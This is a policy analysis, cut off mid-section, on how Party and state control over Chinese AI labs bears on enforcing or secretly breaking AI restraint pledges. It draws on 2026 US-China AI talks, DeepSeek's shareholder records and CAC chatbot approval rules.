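# Party Control over Chinese AI Labs: Does It Make Restraint Pledges Easier to Enforce or Easier to Break in Secret?

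## What has Beijing promised on AI, and why does its control over labs matter?

China has the second-strongest artificial intelligence industry in the world, after the United States. Private companies build most of its leading AI systems, but the one-party state has many ways to influence them. The Chinese Communist Party sets up committees inside companies, regulators decide which chatbots the public may use, state funds own shares in some developers, and officials can stop engineers from travelling abroad. "Beijing" here means the Party leadership and the central government under it. Xi Jinping is the Party's general secretary and the country's president.

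Beijing has been talking to Washington about the dangers of AI since May 2026. Those talks might eventually produce a restraint pledge, a government's promise to limit, slow, test or report some kind of AI development or use. China looks well placed to enforce such a pledge because its government can order a lab to stop, but the same control lets it order the lab to continue in secret.

### The companies, and what they make

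Six developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- Baidu, best known for its search engine, makes Ernie and in 2023 was among the first Chinese firms to put a chatbot before the public.
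- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes Kimi.
- Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, makes the GLM models and goes by Z.ai abroad.
- ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

A model of this kind is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

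All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Developers get it from accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. Engineers count compute in individual additions and multiplications, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ of them. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at a third of that speed would reach the EU's figure in about five weeks, and one thousand would need most of a year. A developer willing to wait can therefore reach the same total with a much smaller and less conspicuous set of chips, which makes a limit harder to enforce.

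### Two ways to break a pledge

Suppose Beijing has promised that no Chinese lab will release a powerful model before government testers have examined it. A start-up is running out of money and a rival is about to launch, so the founder decides to skip the tests. This is a firm-level breach, in which a company breaks the pledge against its own government's wishes. A government with little control over its companies might learn of it only from news reports. But the Chinese founder needs official clearance to offer a chatbot to the public, probably employs some Party members, and may want a local government's help with the next data centre. Officials therefore have several ways to detect and punish a breach, and the founder knows this before deciding. Control should make such breaches rarer, although how reliably Chinese firms obey has to be judged from their actual record.

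In a state-directed breach, the government itself breaks the pledge, through its own bodies or through a company acting on its orders. Officials might decide they want a model that is good at breaking into foreign computer networks, and tell a lab to train it in a state-run data centre, submit nothing to the testers and keep the staff quiet. The same controls that frightened the founder would now help the government cheat. The regulator would have instructions to look elsewhere, the Party committee inside the company could enforce the silence, and an engineer who objected might not be able to leave the country. Insiders would therefore be a much weaker source of warning, but the project might still be discovered, because chips, electricity and large teams all leave traces that no committee can order away.

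Real cases could be less clear-cut than these two. A company might cheat on its own initiative, and officials might find out and overlook it because they like the result. Observers abroad would find that hard to distinguish from a breach ordered by the leadership. Beijing could also blame a state project on a rogue company, but the more tightly a government is known to control its companies, the less believable that excuse is.

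### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Trump administration now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and American officials use the term in these documents to mean AI in general. In most writing on AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and an agreement about such a system would be remarkable.

The first step came out of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue on AI that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already mentioned, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He gave no agenda or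 date. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would come before Xi's autumn visit to the United States and would be the first on AI under this administration. The two teams met in September, alongside consultations on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms that state media use for most meetings.

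During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, to hold the next round of talks in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Chinese text is the seventh item in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording, but it uses "SI" instead of "AI" and adds that Xi agreed to the new term. The Chinese list contains no such agreement.

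The September accounts match on paper, partly because they contain so little. Neither government defined an incident. Bessent later said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but as of mid-November no public statement had settled who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

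Bessent also raised expectations for the next meeting, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would not require either country to test anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and this time the accounts differ. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that the two men "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit This Year* (2026). BigGo is an aggregator, so these quotes may not be exact. At a White House press conference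 the next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

Bessent made a more specific claim, also on 20 November. He told CNBC that, under the two presidents' understanding, a person would always take part in "any military decisions" an SI system makes, and that the technology would not act on its own "for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two phrases differ considerably in scope. A rule covering any military decision would require human involvement when a drone chooses between two trucks, while a rule covering only major actions would let the drone choose and would require someone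 to define "major".

No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which Global Times took from Xinhua. That is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention the military. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

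A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but it is much less well documented. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. The American military is not holding back either. Frudd mentions that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

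The G20 summit in Miami has not yet added to Beijing's promises, because it does not meet until 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to the Russian aif.ru report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On another occasion he said only that China would have some representation, according to the Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). That article also lists new technologies among the summit's main themes, alongside deregulation and energy security.

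### Beijing's position on slowing down

These commitments cover talks, warnings and, if Bessent is right, keeping a person involved in serious uses of force. None is a promise to slow AI development, so a lab in Hangzhou could honour them all and still train the largest model it can afford.

In September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not take up the idea of a slowdown either, and its list of outcomes contains no limit on development. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters in a briefing on the visit that the two countries should use the AI dialogue, jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", and draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The phrase "misuse and abuse" refers to what people do with AI and does not cover how fast it improves.

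Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." AFP quoted him in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and found Xi's tone more measured. Xi spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. In October, Wang said that the two countries could "jointly develop and govern" AI and should discuss globally applicable rules and standards, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Both phrases mention development first. The fairest reading is that Beijing wants rules and a hand in writing them, and that it has neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out.

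Beijing has had no offer to respond to, either. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times, and Bessent told CNBC in November that America must stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. A Chinese official asked to accept a slowdown that autumn could reasonably have wondered whether anyone else was slowing down.

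### Four pledges worth testing

The existing commitments are thin, so it is more useful to ask how Party control would affect stronger ones. Four kinds of commitment cover most of what a serious agreement might contain. The company and state breaches in the table are illustrative.

| Pledge | What Beijing would promise | Nearest thing agreed in 2026 | A company breaks it alone | The state breaks it |
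|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | To tell other governments when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | The September incident channel | A lab hides an accident from regulators | Officials learn of the accident and send no alert |
| Pre-release testing | That no lab releases a powerful model until it has passed safety tests | Talk of exchanging testing methods | A lab releases an untested model | A ministry has a model built for its own use and never releases it |
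| Cap on training compute | That no one trains a model with more than a fixed amount of compute | Nothing | A lab splits one large run across several rented data centres | The run takes place in a closed military data centre |
| Pause | That no one trains models beyond a certain strength for a set period | Nothing | A lab carries on under another project name | One secret project continues while the companies stand still |

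The reward for state cheating varies greatly between pledges. A government that hides an accident mostly saves itself embarrassment, and it risks letting the same fault spread to everyone. A government that secretly trains a model during a pause gains ground on a rival that has stopped, and it gains more the longer the rival keeps its word. The pause requires the most from Chinese companies and would benefit most from Beijing's ability to command them, but it would also give Beijing the strongest reason to cheat.

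Pre-release testing has a different kind of gap, because it doesn't cover models that are never released, such as those kept for hacking or weapons research. Beijing could run perfect tests on models from all six companies above, catch every start-up that tried to avoid testing, and still have a dangerous untested model without breaking the letter of its promise.

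## How does the Party reach inside AI companies?

To enforce any of those pledges, Beijing would need to know what its labs are doing and have someone who could make them stop. The Party and the state have a presence inside companies through Party members on the staff, special shares in some subsidiaries, and ordinary investment. For private companies, the public record falls well short of showing that Beijing runs the labs, though commentators often treat this presence as proof that it does. The record is far better on shareholdings than on what Party members do at work.

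### Party organisations

A Party organisation is a committee, branch or cell of the Communist Party members who work in one place. The Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more full members to form one. Article 18 of the Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, repeats this requirement for companies, including private ones. It also requires them to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, which in practice means a room, some working time and perhaps a budget.

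The three-member threshold is easy to meet. The Party has about 100 million members, roughly one Chinese adult in eleven, and the rate is higher among graduates. A lab with a hundred staff would have nine members at the average rate, so almost every sizeable AI company probably has a branch, whether or not it mentions one. At the end of 2017, the Party's Organisation Department counted Party organisations in about 1.9 million private firms, or 73% of the total, even though most private firms are tiny. That figure may overstate the Party's presence, because local officials were under pressure to raise it and several small firms can share one branch.

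The powers of a company's Party organisation depend heavily on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee has a formal role in running the business. Rules the Party leadership issued at the turn of 2020 require the committee to discuss major business decisions before the board does, and the same person usually serves as Party secretary and chairman. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, trains large AI models. If Beijing wanted the company to halt a training run, it could send the order directly to the Party committee, which has a recognised right to consider the question before the board.

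The Party organisation in a private firm has a much weaker mandate. Under the Party constitution, its job is to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, lead the trade union and the youth league, and protect the interests of everyone involved. These duties don't entitle it to review an investment, a product launch or a training run. The owners can write a larger role into the articles of association, the founding rules that every company files, but the law doesn't require them to.

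A company's Party members are ordinary employees, and their secretary is usually a manager. The secretary of ByteDance's Party committee was Zhang Fuping, who was also the company's editor-in-chief, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), an analysis of Chinese corporate records by the American data company Sayari. Combining the two roles makes sense because ByteDance's political risk lay in what its apps showed people. It is unclear from this who, if anyone, has a similar role among the engineers who train Doubao.

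Alibaba and Baidu both have Party committees, and in 2018 People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, identified Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, as a Party member. Published accounts of such committees mostly describe study sessions, recruitment and volunteer work. They don't show whether either committee has ever had a say over the companies' AI models, Qwen and Ernie. Companies and the Party both have reasons to publicise the committees' harmless activities, so the lack of reported influence over the models is weak evidence either way.

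There is no comparable public record for DeepSeek. Judging by the arithmetic above, it very probably has a Party branch, but that is an inference from a national average. The best-known claim about its Party links comes from Radio Free Asia's Cantonese service, which found "strong connections", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *China’s DeepSee Has Close Ties to Beijing* (January 2025). The article supports the claim with two facts. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had official status as a National High-tech Enterprise, which brings tax breaks and access to subsidies, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on his annual work report. But hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have the high-tech status, and the premier's guests also came from education, health, culture and sport. The meeting shows that the leadership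 had noticed DeepSeek, but it is not evidence that a Party committee has power over the lab.

Even a weak Party organisation could matter to a restraint pledge, because its members have obligations outside the company. When they join, they swear to carry out the Party's decisions and guard its secrets. The company's branch reports to a higher Party committee in the district or industry, so an engineer in the Party who sees the company break the pledge on its own initiative can tell someone who doesn't answer to the founder. If the state directed the breach, the engineer's oath would be a reason to keep quiet. How often Party members report on their employers is unknown, but they are less likely to do so where the branch secretary is a manager whose job depends on the founder.

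### Golden shares

A golden share, which Chinese documents call a "special management share", is a small state stake with rights out of proportion to its size. The idea entered policy in November 2013, when the Party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme that proposed trying such shares at important state media enterprises as they converted into companies. The aim was to let in private money without giving up control of content. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari. State investors then began buying stakes in private internet groups.

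| Group | Subsidiary | Year | State shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke | 2020 | Fund linked to the CAC |
| ByteDance | Beijing Douyin Information Service | 2021 | Fund linked to the CAC |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | Beijing's city broadcaster |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler Information Technology | 2023 | Fund linked to the CAC |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | 2023 | Fund linked to the CAC |

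The state's rights as a shareholder differ from company to company. In Sayari's account, which draws on the Financial Times, they are most extensive at ByteDance. The state took 1% of the subsidiary, and the company appointed Wu Shugang, who had a long career at the CAC, as a director. The subsidiary's charter gives him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. Kuaishou, a short-video company, denied that its state shareholder had any veto.

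The evidence on Alibaba is thinner. On 4 January 2023, an arm of the CAC took a 1% stake in one of the group's digital media subsidiaries in Guangzhou, and a new director with the same name as a CAC official appeared that day, according to a Bloomberg report that The Standard carried. Alibaba's media businesses include the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The director and the official are probably the same person, but the evidence here is only a matching name. Bloomberg found it unclear how Beijing would use the stake, and one market analyst it quoted thought the stake could help Alibaba win approvals for new business and lower the risk of another crackdown.

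As far as these records show, none of the five subsidiaries has training AI models as its main business. Alibaba's Qwen grew out of its cloud division, not a video site. Sayari's cases do not include Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. ByteDance comes closest, because Beijing Douyin was formerly called Beijing ByteDance Technology and is more central to the group than Alibaba's Guangzhou unit is to Alibaba. A director with a vote on the group's top three executives could plausibly influence the people who decide what its AI team builds, but influence over appointments would be a slow way to stop a training run.

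This picture could be out of date. The analysis dates from February 2024, and corporate records don't label golden shares, so researchers have to infer them from a stake's size, its owner and the sudden arrival of a director. Beijing could also extend the practice to chatbot companies. It started with companies that distribute news and video because it cares about what the public sees, and a chatbot that answers political questions for millions of people raises the same concern.

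### DeepSeek's owners

State funds also buy ordinary stakes in AI companies. DeepSeek provides the best evidence of what such a stake gets them, because two funding rounds in 2026 left records in the company register.

DeepSeek long refused outside investors and relied on money from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. It turned to outside investors in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. In April, before the new money arrived, Liang held an economic interest of 84.29% and controlled every vote, according to corporate database figures in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

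The June round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about US$7 billion. Nearly all the outside investors put their money into a limited partnership, which Liang managed while they supplied capital and shared the returns. They got no votes and could not sell for five years, according to The Information, an American technology news site, whose report Reuters summarised in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. They did get financial information and priority in later rounds, and had to disclose who was behind their funds, according to HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*.

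The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), a state-backed vehicle set up in early 2025, got better terms than other investors in DeepSeek. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. Tencent, the internet group, invested ten times as much but got no voting rights and was subject to a lock-up.

Reuters could not verify these terms, and DeepSeek has never announced the round, but the register supports the reported structure. DeepSeek gained two new shareholders on 14 July, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52% and the national AI fund with 0.28%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested indirectly, as partners in Chengli, according to the breakdown in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

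An investment of 1 billion yuan is also roughly consistent with the registered stake. Estimates of DeepSeek's value after the round range from about 320 to 400 billion yuan. At 330 billion, 1 billion yuan buys 0.30%. A stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had invested in DeepSeek through a fund, implies a value of 350.88 billion. At that value, 1 billion yuan buys 0.285%, which is closer to the registered stake.

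The register also leaves unclear what Liang received for his own contribution, which several outlets put at 20 billion yuan. Press reports gave the round as about 51 billion yuan, but the new shares registered in July, 8.8% of the company, were worth about 31 billion at the filing's price. The difference matches Liang's reported contribution, yet his registered capital did not change in July. He may have been paying for the shares he took in April, when his direct stake rose from 1% to 34%, but no filing confirms this.

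The October round was about twice the size. Reuters put it at about 100 billion yuan, double the original target, and noted that many of the interested investors had state backing, in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. The register caught up on 17 November. It now has five shareholders, whose stakes add up to 100%:

| Shareholder | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 | Who casts the votes |
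|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership older than the funding rounds | 66% | 60.2% | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 34% | 31.0% | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for October's investors | none | none | 17.27% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli, for June's investors | none | 8.52% | 7.04% | Liang |
| National AI fund | none | 0.28% | 0.39% | The fund |

The November stakes come from 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), and the first two July figures follow from the registered capital. Liang votes the investors' stakes because he owns 99% of the company that manages both partnerships (刘, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, 2026). He also controls Cheng'en's votes if the April arrangement still holds.

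Reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds more than 80% of the company are out of date, because two funding rounds have since diluted his stake. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* gives an estimate of 67.42% for his direct and indirect holding. Diluting April's 84.29% through the two rounds gives only about 63%, so the estimate must include something else. The difference hardly affects his control, since he casts about 99.6% of the votes.

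Estimates of the October round's size rely more on leaks than on the register, which shows investors committing only 3.44 billion yuan to Chengyan. That is almost exactly a thousand times the registered capital Chengyan took in DeepSeek, so it looks like a bookkeeping convention. The leaks fit the registered percentages. 刘 reported that Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653% of Chengyan, which implies about 104.5 billion for the whole partnership. The national AI fund's new shares would have cost about 1 billion more at the same price, bringing the total to the 105.5 billion that Chinese media reported. The usual figure for the valuation after the round is 615.5 billion yuan, but etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion, which fits the register better.

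State investors supplied 27% of the October money, according to reports that 刘 relayed and DeepSeek has not commented on. That would come to nearly 5% of the company. Most of that money came without voting rights. The investment arm of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, has an indirect stake of about 1.3%, more than three times the national AI fund's, but Liang votes it. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership, someone close to the deal told 杨 (2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*). Investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate.

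### What can a 0.39% vote do?

With 0.4% of the votes, the fund cannot pass or block a shareholder resolution. Under the Company Law, an ordinary resolution in a company like DeepSeek needs more than half the votes, and a merger, a capital increase or a change to the articles needs two-thirds. The fund could not call a special meeting alone, because that takes a tenth of the votes. If Beijing had agreed to a pause and Liang kept training, the fund's managers could have their objection recorded in the minutes, but they would be outvoted.

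Its direct shareholding does give it a right to inspect some company records. Any shareholder in a limited liability company, however small its stake, may read and copy the articles, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and may ask to inspect the account books. Those books should show large chip purchases and large bills for rented computing, which someone who knew what to look for could use to spot a training run that broke a compute cap. Tencent and China Mobile, as partners in Liang's vehicles, have no such right against DeepSeek itself. 杨 reported that October's investors received little information about the company even while deciding whether to buy.

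The fund may have more than this. A board seat or a veto would normally appear in the articles of association or in a private agreement, and the public register shows neither in full. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* noted that DeepSeek also filed new articles and a further change of investors on 24 November, but gave no details. A 0.39% stake with a board seat or a veto would effectively be a golden share. No report has described either, so for now it is safer to assume that the fund has an ordinary vote on unusually good terms.

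### Command or access?

There is a decent case for seeing these tools as a form of command. The ByteDance charter, if the reports of it are right, gives a former CAC official a voice in choosing the group's leaders, which goes well beyond keeping the state informed. The national AI fund was the only outside investor exempt from Liang's rules, although it invested only a tenth as much as Tencent, evidently because someone thought it unwise to treat the state like other investors. The formal limits may also matter less than they seem to, because a founder who expects to need official goodwill next year will listen even to a director with one vote or a Party secretary with no vote.

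But that last argument is about the government's power over companies in general. If a founder listens because the government can refuse a licence, delay a stock-market listing or stop his staff from travelling abroad, his obedience comes from those powers, and the state's share or the Party cell only conveys the message. Beijing would have the same power over a company with no state shareholder. A case in which a state director or Party committee forced a private AI lab to drop a project its founder wanted to keep would support the stronger view, but no such case is on the public record. DeepSeek offers some evidence the other way, since state-owned companies accepted a deal that left them without votes, and a state investor that would not accept it had to drop out.

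At private labs, I think these channels give the Party information and access more than the power to give orders, with ByteDance the most likely exception. But at state-owned developers, the Party committee takes part in major decisions.

DeepSeek's structure would make it easier for the government to break a restraint pledge in secret, because officials would need the cooperation of only one man, who controls nearly every vote and tells his investors little. Thirty-one outside investors, including some of China's largest companies, joined in October, but their stakes give them no right to ask what the lab is training. A stock-market listing would make secrecy somewhat harder, since listed companies have to publish regular accounts and disclose major events. DeepSeek has reportedly hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare a Shanghai listing, with a target of 2027. However, Chinese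 securities rules let listed companies withhold information that the government classifies as a state secret.

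## What can regulators order a Chinese AI lab to do or stop?

Beijing's clearest legal power over an AI lab is that companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before they can offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC uses this power mostly to control what chatbots write about politics. A lab doesn't need such approval to train a model or to keep a finished model for its own use. Officials extended their powers over labs' investors, staff and data in 2026, but none of those powers limits how capable a model may be.

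### From filing to launch

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The CAC's April draft had required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, which no developer could meet. According to a policy history from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, regulators softened the final text after Chinese scholars objected in print and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

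Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or help people organise has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. Regulators apply that description to practically every public chatbot and image generator. Much of the procedure is unwritten. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers:

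1. The company files its algorithm through an online CAC system, describing what the algorithm does and how the company has assessed it. The CAC built this system in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, and lawyers describe the step as largely a formality.
2. The company tests the model itself. It sends in the results, along with its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
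3. The company opens test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, for as many rounds as it takes.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company can launch.

The lawyers disagreed about some of the details, including whether provincial offices run the tests or only pass the papers to headquarters.

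The company's own tests follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud arm, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires a developer to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks.

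Companies need a bank of 2,000 test questions, which they must update at least monthly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 9to5Mac (2025). A chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of the prompts meant to draw out forbidden content, such as calls to subvert the state. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* cites a 2024 Financial Times finding that models could refuse no more than 5% of questions in the safety tests. The two limits presumably apply to different questions, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything that mentions politics.

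These checks cover forbidden content in a model's output and don't measure what the model can do. A model that could find unknown flaws in a bank's software would pass as easily as one that couldn't, as long as both gave acceptable answers about Tiananmen Square. The CAC doesn't publish the officials' own tests, so they may go further, but the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected content to be the priority.

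### How long it takes, and how many get through

Approval usually takes months. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that testing had taken months of trial and error. In February 2026, Beijing city officials announced that the average approval time had fallen from four months to two after they began guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing leads the country in approvals, with 216 models, so a start-up in a smaller place could easily wait longer.

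Apple waited even longer. It agreed in 2025 to use Alibaba's technology for its AI features in China, but regulators did not clear the features for iPhones until July 2026. Tablets and laptops needed a separate registration, which followed in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained the delay, and trade politics may have contributed as much as safety concerns.

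The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 190 generative AI services by August 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that run on a model the CAC has already approved only have to register with a local office, and another 955 had done so by then.

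In September and October alone the CAC approved 133 services, more than two a day. Officials can't be studying each one very deeply at that pace, and one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up. That matters for a pledge to test models before release, because examining a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, and the current system has to process hundreds of customer-service bots. But only a few labs train models powerful enough to need this examination, so the CAC could treat them separately.

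Scholars have disagreed over whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan has argued that officials treat registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. For public chatbots, the test accounts and repeated rounds support Sheehan's view. A company never fails outright, but it can stay in step four indefinitely, and the CAC publishes only successful registrations.

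Officials can still inspect a service after launch under Article 19 of the Measures, and the company must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works. If the company won't correct a violation, officials can suspend the service. Enforcement reaches small operators too. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

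### The research exemption

Article 2 of the Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The April 2023 draft mentioned research and development in its scope and had no such exemption. Regulators added the exemption that summer, when Chinese officials were most worried about having fallen behind ChatGPT.

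DeepSeek could therefore spend six months training a model far larger than any it has released, and the Measures would not require it to tell the CAC. If its engineers then used the model only for their own research, the company would never have to file. The CAC would first formally review the model when DeepSeek wanted to put it into its public app, after training had ended.

The Measures apply to services for the mainland public, which leaves other gaps. Products for business customers mostly escape the stricter procedure, although industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes read the rule broadly and include them. A company can also launch abroad while it waits for approval at home. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights for anyone to download, often on foreign websites, and it is doubtful that these uploads count as a service to the mainland public. The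 Measures could therefore keep Moonshot's Kimi out of Chinese app stores without preventing the release of the same model abroad.

Later rules have mostly been limited to services. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) survey them in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, from the algorithm rules of 2022 to this year's rules on human-like chatbots, which took effect on 15 July. The chatbot rules set security duties for the whole life of a service, but they count that life from deployment, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The national standard does cover training, since it calls for developers to check their data and look for backdoors. But it defines generative AI services as services to the public, so it leaves the exemption in place. Draft rules on agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will not be binding until Beijing issues a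 final version.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a basis for future rules, but it doesn't require a lab to get permission before training a model. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) notes that the amendment also raised the penalties for cybersecurity violations. The top fine is 10 million yuan, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek reportedly raised in October.

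One set of rules does apply to research, the trial rules on science and technology ethics that took effect in December 2023. They require an ethics review before anyone develops models that can sway public opinion, or highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. The institution's own ethics committee reviews the project first, and outside experts then check its decision. A determined regulator could build on these rules, but they set no limit on compute or capability, and a company's committee is unlikely to stop a project the company depends on.

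A general AI law could close the gap. Beijing put off plans for one while it focused on catching up with American companies, but in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, called for faster work on it.

### Investors and the Manus case

The NDRC also hosts the office that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Since 2021 that office has been able to forbid a deal or order the parties to reverse a completed one.

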